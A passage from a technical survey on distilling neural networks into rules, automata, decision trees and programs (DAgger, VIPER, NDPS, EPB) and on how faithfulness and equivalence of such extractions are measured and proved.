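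One of the five languages consists of strings over 0, 1 and 2 that contain at least one 0 and have only 2s after the last 0. C-RASP cannot express it, so Huang and colleagues consider the failure consistent with the theory. But the theory also predicts that the network would not generalise, and it did. They suggest that their test inputs were too easy, which is plausible because *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) describes persistent errors by transformers on an equivalent task.

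A successful decompilation is more informative than a failed one because it produces a program that anyone can test against the network. A failure may reflect a complicated network or a limitation of the method. The method is seriously limited as a way to check networks for mistakes, because it cannot decompile most networks that make many mistakes. Huang and colleagues also point out that it is unlikely to turn a whole language model into a short program, though they think it might work for parts of one.

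### Automata from transformers

Other researchers extract finite automata from transformers instead of RASP programs. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a 2024 method that treats the transformer as a black box, approximates its text generation with an automaton that has continuous states, and then converts this into a finite automaton. Da Silva and Yovine's grammar learner, described earlier, also needs only the network's answers. These approaches don't require replacing layer normalisation, but they also don't show how the network computes its answers.

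Researchers can also look for an automaton's states inside the network. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025), the researchers trained transformers on three languages with known automata, then trained a linear classifier to predict the automaton's state from the transformer's internal vectors. The transformers learned two of the languages perfectly. On the third, the best transformer was right for 98.3% of symbols, and its shortcoming was clearer in its internal vectors than in its answers. This method requires a known automaton, so it cannot discover an unknown one. Even a perfect classifier would show only that the vectors contain information about the state. Testing whether the network uses that information would require an ablation.

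## How is learned behaviour distilled into trees or code?

A rule list or an automaton only has to match its network on given inputs, but a copy of a policy must also cope with the situations its own mistakes lead to, because its actions affect which inputs it receives next. The purpose of extraction usually differs too. People who distil a control policy into a tree or a program mostly want to use the result in place of the network, because they can check it, so its performance matters more than its fidelity to the network.

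Such policies usually come from reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In cart-pole, for example, the policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, and earns a point for every time step until the pole falls.

### Copying a policy with DAgger

The obvious method, training a decision tree on a record of the network's states and actions, works badly because the record contains only states that the network reaches. Once the tree makes a mistake, it may be in a state unlike any of them, where it is likely to make another. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

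Suppose a run lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost. If a copy π disagrees with the network π* on a share ε of the states that the network visits, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

and in some tasks the cost really does grow this fast. With an ε of 0.1% and 200 steps, the extra cost could be as high as 40, although a recording of the network would contain only one disagreement in every five runs.

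Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects training data from the copy's own runs:

1. Run the network, and record the states and its actions.
2. Train a copy on the record.
3. Run the copy, and note the states it reaches.
4. Query the network for the action it would take in each of these states, and add the answers to the record.
5. Train a new copy on the whole record and return to step 3. After a set number of rounds, keep the best copy.

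The error ε now refers to states that the copy visits, and the bound becomes, up to a constant,

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the network takes over immediately afterwards. If the network can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the new bound is no better than the old one.

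Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger with teachers that weren't neural networks. In a kart-racing game, a copy trained only on a human expert's laps kept falling off the track even when they added more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and never showed how to recover. DAgger's copy stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, the teacher was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. A copy trained only on the planner's play often got stuck right in front of an obstacle, while DAgger's copies reached such positions during training and learned to get out of them.

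### Critical states and VIPER

DAgger treats all disagreements alike, which can lead it to the wrong policy. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an example, shown here with illustrative numbers. A policy starts in the middle of a corridor. The right end gives a reward of 29.5, and a square one step down from the last square before the left end gives 30. The network walks left and steps down to collect the 30. A policy that always goes left agrees with the network on every square but one and gets nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but gets 29.5.

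Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, VIPER, therefore also uses the network's estimates of future reward. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the network afterwards, and V(s) the total from following the network straight away. The loss of a copy π in state s is

ℓ(s, π) = V(s) − Q(s, π(s))

This is the reward lost by taking the copy's action. Its average over the states the copy visits, multiplied by T, equals the difference in total reward between the network and the copy.

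Ordinary tree-learning programs can't minimise this loss directly. VIPER gets around this by giving each state a weight, the most that a wrong action there could cost:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Suppose the pole in cart-pole is upright, and the two possible pushes lead to future rewards of 100 and 99. The state's weight is the difference, 1. If the pole is about to fall and the pushes lead to rewards of 90 and 10, the weight is 80. In each round, VIPER collects states as DAgger does, then draws a new training set from the recorded states with probabilities proportional to their weights, so the second state is 80 times as likely to be drawn as the first. A standard program called CART then learns a tree from the new set. After the last round, VIPER returns the tree that performs best. If a network gives only a probability for each action, the logarithm of that probability serves as Q.

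The accompanying theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, one of the policies found in N rounds satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + Tε_N + Õ(1)

where J is now the negative of total reward and ε_N is the weighted training error. The last term is a constant apart from logarithmic factors. N must be of the order of ℓ²T² log(1/δ), where ℓ is the largest possible loss in one state. The factor u has disappeared from the bound, but critical states still count, because mistakes there raise ε_N. A policy that is accurate in critical states gets a good bound even if it often disagrees with the network elsewhere.

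This guarantee doesn't strictly apply to VIPER's trees. The proof requires a convex loss, which has no suboptimal local minima where training can get stuck, and the loss for trees isn't convex. Even where the theorem holds, it concerns average reward, so a policy that satisfies it could still fail disastrously in rare cases. Ruling out such failures requires a separate proof about the finished tree.

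### What Bastani and colleagues could check

Their largest test of tree size was the Atari game Pong. The network played from screen images and always won 21–0. The trees instead received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. Weighting the states made the trees much smaller:

| Score (maximum 21) | Nodes needed by VIPER | Nodes needed by DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
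| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

For the 769-node tree, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the seven numbers could change before the tree's action changed, by finding the nearest leaf with a different action. This took under 3 seconds for each of five random states, compared with 36 to 40 seconds for the DAgger tree. Reluplex, a leading network verifier of the time, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Reluplex checked a separate network that took the seven numbers as input, so neither calculation applies to the network that had taught the tree. Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2018, so the timings are now mainly of historical interest.

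Proving that a policy never loses requires exact rules for how the game responds, which Bastani and colleagues didn't have for Atari Pong. They wrote a simplified version with a wall in place of the opponent, and VIPER extracted a 31-node tree that scored perfectly in test games. They set out to prove that a ball falling from the upper half of the screen is always moving up again within 40 steps. Only the paddle can send the ball back up, and the ball then returns to the upper half, so the same argument covers the next bounce and games of any length. Both the game and the tree are linear within each of finitely many regions, so the claim can be written as a formula of linear inequalities. Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, can then search for a starting state that violates it.

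Z3 found one. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The original network didn't lose in this case, so the fault came from the distillation, though Bastani and colleagues point out that the network may have had other losing cases. They found two repairs, each sufficient by itself. One was a new test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the affected region. The other was to lengthen the paddle from 8 units to 9, which changes the game and leaves the tree alone. After either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. (A later section asks what such proofs imply for the network.)

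In cart-pole, a tree with a single test and two leaves achieved a perfect score. Bastani and colleagues used the Z3 solver to prove that it keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten steps and with simplified physics. They also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the system returns to balance after a small disturbance. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. To get a three-node tree that they could prove stable near the balance point, they had to distil a controller from classical control theory instead of the network.

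The trees get much larger on harder tasks. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. Bastani and colleagues do not report proving any properties of this tree.

More recent results show a similar limit. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) distilled networks for ten control tasks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. The trees scored about as well as the networks on most tasks, and better on one version of a moon-landing task (233 against 149). But the tree scored 5,023 on HalfCheetah against the network's 8,898, and 1,815 on Walker2d, a walking robot, against 3,917. Ringer and Tokic suspect that 1,024 leaves were too few for these two tasks.

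They then shortened the trees by removing the branches that a policy uses least. After each cut, they ran the shorter tree and undid the cut if reward fell too far, because some rarely used branches turned out to be crucial. This check only protects branches that matter during the test runs, so the method could still remove a branch for an emergency that never occurs in those runs.

### Short programs for racing cars

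A program can use arithmetic and memory that a plain tree lacks. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for programs that drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS, using readings from 29 sensors. A person first supplies a sketch, which restricts the form of the program. The sketch for TORCS allowed if-then-else branches, each containing a PID controller. This standard engineering device calculates an action from the gap between a sensor reading and its target, the sum of recent gaps, and how fast the reading is changing.

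Their method, NDPS, starts with a trained network. It generates programs similar in structure to the current best one, tunes their constants to match the network's actions, and keeps the closest match. It then drives a lap with this program, labels the new states with the network's actions as DAgger does, and repeats until the reward stops improving. One of the programs it found for acceleration is equivalent to this:

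```
if |track position| < 0.001: target = 0.44
else:                        target = 0.40
acceleration = 3.97 * (target - rpm)
             + 0.01 * (sum of last five gaps)
             + 48.79 * (previous rpm - rpm)
```

The program sets a slightly higher target engine speed when the car is almost in the middle of the track, and uses only 2 of the 29 sensors. Verma and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds.

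| Controller | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| Program found by NDPS | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| Program found without the network | 2:07 | none in 12 hours |
| Program trained only on the network's own laps | none in 12 hours | none in 12 hours |
| Program found without a sketch | none in 12 hours | none in 12 hours |

The fourth row is what we would expect from Ross and colleagues' argument. The last row shows how much the result depended on the person who wrote the sketch.

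Verma and colleagues proved some properties of the programs that the verifiers of the time could not have proved for the network. For example, they proved that if engine speed has hardly changed over the last few readings, the program above changes its acceleration command by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. This is a much weaker result than proving that the car stays on the track.

The best network may also be one that no short program can imitate well. The follow-up paper, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019), calls the resulting loss of performance the distillation gap. Its method, PROPEL, is designed to keep this gap small. PROPEL starts with a program, trains a neural network to make small corrections to the program's actions, finds a new program that imitates the two together, and repeats.

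The experiments covered five tracks, with 25 training runs per track for each kind of controller. The networks crashed in 40% of runs on Aalborg and 92% on Alpine-2. NDPS programs and VIPER trees crashed exactly as often as the networks they had copied. PROPEL's programs crashed in 12% of runs on Aalborg and 16% on Alpine-2, and were faster than the NDPS programs. But PROPEL started from a simple handwritten controller that was very slow and never crashed. When it started from trained networks instead, it too failed on several tracks.

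Both papers also found that programs trained on one track could often drive on others where networks crashed. Later results suggest that this was due more to cautious driving than to short programs capturing something more general. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs drove more slowly, so they retrained the networks with a reward that put less emphasis on speed. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the first training track, but 76% of those also completed one new track and 69% completed the other. Of the 15 networks trained on Aalborg, four learned to complete it, and all four also completed both of its test tracks.

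A policy written as a program may also contain a weighted sum, like the one a single network unit computes. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents a rule for choosing the next factory job. The rule gives priority to the job with the most work left if a weighted sum of five features is above zero. The signs of the weights show that this happens when many operations are available and their durations are similar.

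### Language models that write the copy

Language models can now write and revise the programs, so nobody has to define a small programming language to search in. *Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write programs that imitate two networks, POMO and LEHD, which plan routes one stop at a time. The two tasks were finding a short round trip through 50 or 100 cities and planning deliveries for a vehicle that must return to the depot when it runs out of goods.

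EPB copies the original network using several programs and a router. Each program scores the possible next stops by some rule, such as favouring isolated cities that would require a long detour later. The router, a small neural network, sets how much weight each program gets in the current situation. Training alternates between adjusting the router by gradient descent and improving the programs. For each program, the method collects the states where the program had a large influence, chose the wrong stop and differed most from the original network. A language model then writes a criticism based on these failures and revises the code. When progress stalls, the language model writes new programs for states that every existing program gets wrong, and the method deletes programs that add little.

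Duan and colleagues compared this with an ordinary decision tree and with single programs that coding agents wrote and tuned. The ranges cover three networks per task. Extra cost is how much longer the copy's routes were than the network's when each took its top choice at every step.

| Copy | Agreement, round trips | Extra cost, round trips | Agreement, deliveries | Extra cost, deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
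| Decision tree | 84.7–85.6% | 16.5–20.1% | 66.9–70.8% | 21.9–28.6% |
| One program by GPT-6 | 84.2–85.9% | 9.7–11.5% | 64.8–68.6% | 14.9–16.4% |
| One program by Fable 5.1 | 84.6–85.2% | 8.1–9.5% | 63.5–66.7% | 13.2–14.4% |
| EPB | 94.1–94.8% | 2.6–3.8% | 85.1–86.5% | 2.9–3.9% |

Always going to the nearest unvisited city matches about 83% of decisions in good round trips, and the single programs were barely better, which makes the agreement figures less impressive. The table also shows again that some mistakes lengthen routes more than others. On round trips, the tree agreed with the networks about as often as the programs by GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 did, but its routes were much longer. EPB disagreed with the networks on about one delivery decision in seven, yet its routes were less than 4% longer.

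EPB's code also helped to find and fix a weakness. When all the cities lay in a narrow diagonal band, EPB's round trips were 24% longer than those of a strong conventional solver, because every program favoured nearby cities and left none for the way back. Duan and colleagues added penalties for distance and three programs whose routes go out along one side of the band and return along the other. This cut the excess to 7%. The original network's excess was 38%, and adding a similar rule to its output reduced it only to 37%.

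EPB's routes were 15% shorter than those of the POMO network it had copied when both were tested on round trips through 500 cities, far more cities than in training. EPB is therefore a better replacement for POMO, but studying EPB would not reveal POMO's weakness on large problems.

EPB is only partly readable because the router remains a neural network, but the programs can be short. Strict limits on complexity cut the code for one POMO copy from 537 statements to 51, while the extra route length, measured with a more thorough search for routes, rose only from 0.03% to 0.58%.

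### Searching for a program directly

Someone who only needs a checkable controller could skip the network and search for a program directly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 54 papers on policies that are understandable by design and 34 on readable substitutes for existing policies. Direct search did badly in 2018, when NDPS without its network produced a program that took twice as long to lap the easier track and found none for the harder one. A small change to a program can change its reward unpredictably, whereas its match to a network's actions changes much more smoothly, which makes the search easier.

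Language models have weakened this argument, since they have already learned many useful strategies. Rajabpour and colleagues used FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly proposes improvements to the best programs so far, to write a program that finds the shortest path through a maze with few walls. After 21 rounds it had produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that works on mazes of any size. Networks trained on the same task hardly ever succeeded, even on small mazes. Rajabpour and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept, because it comes from a single run and breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant squares.

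Zheng, Ren and He (2026), in *Program Distillation*, made a broader comparison on 27 control tasks. A language model starts with a poor program, tests it, studies the results and rewrites it, typically up to 30 times. Despite the name, the method doesn't copy a trained policy. The knowledge comes from the language model, and the finished program runs without it. Scores range from 0 to 1:

| Method | 11 tasks with discrete actions | 16 tasks with continuous actions | All 27 tasks |
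|---|---|---|---|
| Programs by Claude Opus 5 | 0.864 | 0.633 | 0.728 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Sol | 0.846 | 0.524 | 0.655 |
| Programs by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.588 | 0.343 | 0.443 |
| Networks trained with PPO | 0.733 | 0.603 | 0.656 |

Overall, five of the ten language models beat PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but only three beat it on tasks with continuous actions, such as making robots walk. Ringer and Tokic's trees also fell furthest behind their networks on these tasks. The PPO networks were small, with two layers of 64 units, and Zheng and colleagues trained each one only once, for at most a million steps. With more training, PPO might have matched the language models that beat it.

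The language models mostly succeeded by finding a good strategy early. On average, the first improvement accounted for 69% of a run's total gain. Changes to a program's structure were slightly less likely to help than changes to its constants, but the structural changes that did help usually helped much more. This may explain why direct search now works better than it did in 2018, when a program's structure came from a human sketch and blind enumeration.

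Zheng and colleagues didn't distil the PPO networks into programs, so their results don't show whether direct search or distillation gives the better controller. They also report no proofs, although their programs should be easier to check than the networks. Direct search can't replace distillation for a network that is already in use, because a program written from scratch isn't derived from that network.

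## How is faithfulness measured, and what do the measures miss?

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by fidelity on held-out samples, which are inputs not used in the extraction. This works for any network and any program but supports only a limited conclusion.

### What a sample can establish

If the program and the network disagree on a share p of the inputs from some distribution, the probability of seeing no disagreement in n independent samples is

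(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The chance of seeing no disagreement in n samples drops to 5% when pn is about 3, where p is the true disagreement rate. After n samples without a disagreement, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. With 30,000 samples, the limit is 0.01%. One disagreement raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

The calculation assumes that nobody used the samples to build or choose the program. Someone who tests 1,000 candidate programs on the same samples and keeps one with no disagreements has to replace 3/n with about 10/n, because with so many candidates, a poor program is much more likely to match on every sample by luck.

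Even a very low limit allows serious disagreements. With a limit of 0.01%, a network that makes ten million decisions a day could differ from the program on 1,000 of them, always in the same kind of situation. The limit also applies only to the distribution that the samples came from. The parity automaton described earlier agrees with its network on 254 of the 256 strings of eight symbols, but disagrees with it on every string that consists of a 1 followed by seven or more 0s. Random samples also cannot rule out behaviour that someone deliberately trained a network to show only on rare inputs.

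High fidelity can also be easy to get. If a network answers "no" 95% of the time, a program that always answers "no" has a fidelity of 95%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

This score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the program that always answers "no". Another safeguard is to report fidelity separately for the cases the network gets wrong. Lal and Mithal's figures revealed the weakness of their shortened rules for nursery admissions in this way.

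### Whole sequences and worst cases

When a network gives an answer at every position in a sequence, fidelity depends on whether one counts symbols or whole sequences. A program that agrees with the network on 99% of symbols, with the disagreements scattered at random, matches a whole sequence of 50 symbols only 61% of the time. Huang and colleagues count whole sequences, so under the same assumptions their 90% threshold requires agreement on about 99.8% of symbols. The threshold still allows a program to fail on one sequence in ten, and those failures could make up an entire category of inputs. The measure also compares only the most likely next symbol, so a program that gives a symbol 99% probability counts as matching a network that gives it 51%.

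Another approach is to look for the inputs with the worst agreement, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024). They tested three published circuits from language models, each for a different task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a necklace to", where the answer is Mary. They replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with activity from another sentence. They calculated the KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's, which is zero only if the two are identical.

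The divergence for this task averaged 5.15 across a million pairs of sentences and reached 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The average may be high partly because their test was harsher than the original, in which the two sentences differed only in the names. But a circuit for a different task, naming a year later than a given one, did much better on a similar test. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's.

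They also calculated how many samples are needed to bound a high percentile of the divergence. With 1,049 independent samples, one can be 95% confident that the true 99th percentile is no higher than the sample's 99.5th. A similar bound on the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence, needs 31,236 samples. A sample can't bound the maximum unless it covers every input.

### Inputs unlike the training data

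A program can match its network almost perfectly on familiar inputs but much less well on unfamiliar ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified how one attention head compares positions. One simplification replaced each internal vector with the centre of its cluster, much as automaton extraction does. Another kept only the directions in which the vectors vary most.

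With four directions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns that had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often differed from it. Anyone who studied only the simplified version would therefore have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

A third simplification made each position attend only to the highest-scoring position, as a Transformer Program does. This version also matched the original on new patterns, but it had the opposite effect on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better than the original. A program can therefore match the original on one kind of unfamiliar input and differ from it on another.

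Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks they had trained to complete Java code. After they simplified one head that helps copy earlier words, the network's predictions for repeated words matched the original's 75% of the time on Java, but as little as 61% of the time on programming languages that weren't in the training data.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) suggests a reason. Networks can represent an easy feature much more strongly than a hard one, even when they use both. In one small network, keeping two directions preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until at least four were kept. If familiar inputs can mostly be handled with the strong features, a test on those inputs won't show that the weak ones are missing.

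The same problem affects simple formulas fitted to a network's outputs. When outputs are numbers, exact agreement is rare, so researchers often measure fidelity by R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the formula accounts for. Eshbaugh (*Faithful to What?*, 2025) trained a network to predict California house prices using only the middle 80% of the income range, then fitted a linear formula to the network. The formula's fidelity was about 0.65 in that range and 0.29 for the lowest-income tenth of homes.

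### Same outputs, different mechanism

A program may also match a model's outputs but reach them differently. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, distinguish external fidelity, which concerns outputs, from internal fidelity, which concerns how a model reaches them. A common test of internal fidelity compares how the inputs rank by importance in the program and in the original model. This test is indirect, because two programs can rely on the same inputs but combine them differently.

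Comparing outputs can't establish that an extracted program works the same way as the network, even with unlimited samples. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small noisy network with feedback loops and another that passes its signal along a chain. Two steps after any input, both networks have exactly the same probability distribution over outputs. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

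The most direct test is an interchange intervention, which swaps internal activity between two runs. For a network that tracks whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, it works like this:

1. Run the network on 10, which is odd, and separately on 11, which is even.
2. In the first run, replace the activity of some chosen units with their activity from the second.
3. Let the first run continue by reading a 0.
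4. Check the answer. If the chosen units carry the parity, the network should now answer "even", although it has read 100.

Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer that the program predicts. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks on parity, all of which reached 100% accuracy, and looked for the smallest set of units in each with an interchange accuracy above 90%. This set contained two units in ten of the networks, three in 19 and four in one. The networks all track the same variable as the two-state automaton, but they store it differently. This difference matters much more for monitoring or editing the variable than for just knowing the algorithm.

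Claims about mechanisms have sampling limits too. He and colleagues prove that a procedure sure to confirm a true claim, with a probability of at most α of confirming a false one, needs on average at least

ln(1/α) / D

experiments. Here D is how much information an experiment gives, on average, for distinguishing the network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. For the two networks with identical outputs, D is zero if one looks only at inputs and outputs, so no number of trials is enough. For claims that a small set of units carries a variable, D shrinks with the square of the gap between the set's success rate and the required threshold. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of experiments.

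The results of ablation tests also depend on which connections are kept. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes at least one of them. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared this with keeping only the connections in the circuit. Keeping the extra connections made circuits look more accurate by up to 85 percentage points.

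### Many explanations that pass

An explanation can score perfectly on both ablations and swaps and still not be the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network has two hidden layers of three units and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", and the intermediate steps differ.

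Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in this network that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, they could interpret each circuit as a combination of logic gates in about 536 ways, all consistent with the units' activity. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange accuracy, and the researchers found 159 ways to map them onto the network.

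Larger networks made this worse, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but no network in the experiments on size had just one interpretation. XOR is an extreme case because it has only four noise-free inputs on which a wrong explanation could fail. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

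Redundancy is one reason an incomplete explanation can pass an ablation test. Suppose a network computes the same yes/no answer in two separate parts, A and B, and outputs "yes" if either part does. Removing either part alone leaves the output unchanged, so an explanation that mentions only A passes the test, and so does one that mentions only B. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions. Here, one could take a run where both parts compute "no" and change only A's result to "yes". The output would become "yes", which would refute the explanation that leaves out A. Doing the same to B would refute the explanation that leaves out B.

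The paper is named after a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper recommends also running each interpretability method on a network with random weights. If the method produces an equally convincing explanation of the random network, its explanation of the trained network is weak evidence of how that network works.

Conflicting explanations occur in practice too. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite two papers that gave apparently valid but incompatible accounts of the same model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between explanations by criteria such as simplicity, success on new data and how hard it is to adjust the explanation to fit contrary evidence. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough, because it didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

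Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much explanations depend on the analyst's choices. The study analysed GPT-2 small on the task of completing sentences with the right name, varying the search method, the type of ablation, the score and other choices, using only settings from published software. Mahale summarised each of the 7,561 resulting circuits in a short standard statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late ones.

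Part of this variation comes from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and considered only the location, the statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The analyses therefore carried some information, but not enough for a single analysis to be reliable.

Different circuits may also be versions of one explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five language models, using words that ranged from rare to common. The circuits looked different, but connections found with words of one frequency also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared across most frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. But Mahale found almost no correlation between the behaviour of the circuits in his study, with a kappa of 0.015. Both results could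 be right, because the studies used different tasks, and Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the inputs while keeping the search method fixed.

### When two explanations are equivalent

For such cases, Sun and Toneva define two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so their test generates variants of each of the two networks being compared by altering components outside its known circuit. It then checks whether a network's internal vectors resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If they don't, the test treats the two networks as having the same explanation, without having to identify it.

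This test separated sorting programs from counting programs. Sun and Toneva also applied it to language models on the name-completion task. Scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

The definition depends on how detailed the explanation is. If an explanation specifies only the output for each input, every network with those outputs implements it, whereas only one network implements an explanation that specifies every internal number. The test also needs a circuit, so the instability that Mahale found may affect it too.

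### Fidelity or accuracy

As the first section explained, Zhou proposes resolving the fidelity-accuracy dilemma by judging rules on fidelity if they are meant to explain a network and on accuracy if they are meant to replace it. Consistency and comprehensibility matter in both cases. If replacement rules are already more accurate than the network, raising their fidelity to 100% would make them less accurate.

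Eshbaugh's experiment on predicting medical insurance costs shows how far the two can diverge. Accuracy here is the R² between predictions and actual costs:

| Model | Fidelity to the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | – | 0.87 |
| Linear formula fitted to the network | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Linear formula fitted to the data | not reported | 0.78 |

The formula fitted to the network imitates it well but predicts costs less accurately than a formula of the same kind fitted without it. By Zhou's argument, the first formula should be used to study the network and the second to predict costs. The exact size of the gap is somewhat suspect, because if all the figures described the same data and both formulas were the best possible fits, a simple linear correction would raise the network's accuracy from 0.87 to 0.98.

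The housing experiment shows that we can't tell from fidelity whether a formula is more or less accurate than the network it copies. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle income range and the highest-income tenth. The formula's typical error was larger than the network's in the middle range (0.72 against 0.52) but smaller at high incomes (0.84 against 0.93).

A program extracted to explain a network that stays in use should be tested for fidelity, with separate figures for inputs the network gets wrong and for unfamiliar inputs. If the explanation also covers how the network reaches its answers, it should pass interchange intervention tests that rival explanations fail. A program that will replace the network needs to be tested for accuracy or reward under the conditions in which it will run, and it doesn't have to work the same way as the network.

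None of the sampled measures is enough to prove something about the network, because a single disagreement outside the sample could be the counterexample. The program and the network must agree on every input that the specification covers, and showing this requires its own proof, as the next section explains. If they do, anything proved about the program's outputs on those inputs also holds for the network's, even if the two compute them by different mechanisms.

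## Can an extracted rule be proved to hold of the network itself?

Software can often prove that a rule holds of a small network, sometimes within seconds. A rule such as "if the inputs lie in this region, the output is C" is a specification, so proving it means showing that no input in the region gets a different output. The proof doesn't depend on where the rule came from, so someone can guess a rule or extract it from samples, and prove it afterwards.

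### Validity interval analysis

Thrun's method from 1994, validity interval analysis, gives each unit an interval that its output must lie in, then looks for contradictions between the intervals. Suppose the rule is "if the inputs lie in box I, the output is above θ", where a box is a set of intervals, one for each input. The method checks the rule in five steps:

1. Give each input its interval from I, and each hidden unit its full range (0 to 1 for the S-shaped units Thrun used).
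2. Assume the opposite of the conclusion by giving the output the interval from 0 to θ.
3. Work forwards. For each unit, find the smallest and largest weighted sum that the intervals in the previous layer allow, and narrow the unit's interval to match.
4. Work backwards. For each unit, find the smallest and largest output that is compatible with the intervals in the next layer, and narrow its interval again.
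5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes or some unit has no possible value left.

If a unit has no possible value left, no input in the box can give an output of θ or less, which proves the rule. If the intervals stop shrinking before that, the rule may be false, or it may be true but the intervals are too coarse to show it.

Steps 3 and 4 use linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. It applies here because an S-shaped function always increases, so limits on a unit's output translate into limits on its weighted sum, which is linear in the outputs of the previous layer.

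The four-input unit from the first section has weights of 4, 3, 3 and 1.5 and fires when the sum exceeds 5. The claim that it fires exactly when at least two of a, b and c are on splits into six rules about boxes. Each rule fixes two of a, b and c and lets the other two inputs take any value from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Possible weighted sums | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If a and b are on, the unit fires | 7 to 11.5 | proved |
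| If a and c are on, the unit fires | 7 to 11.5 | proved |
| If b and c are on, the unit fires | 6 to 11.5 | proved |
| If a and b are off, it does not fire | 0 to 4.5 | proved |
| If a and c are off, it does not fire | 0 to 4.5 | proved |
| If b and c are off, it does not fire | 0 to 5.5 | not proved |

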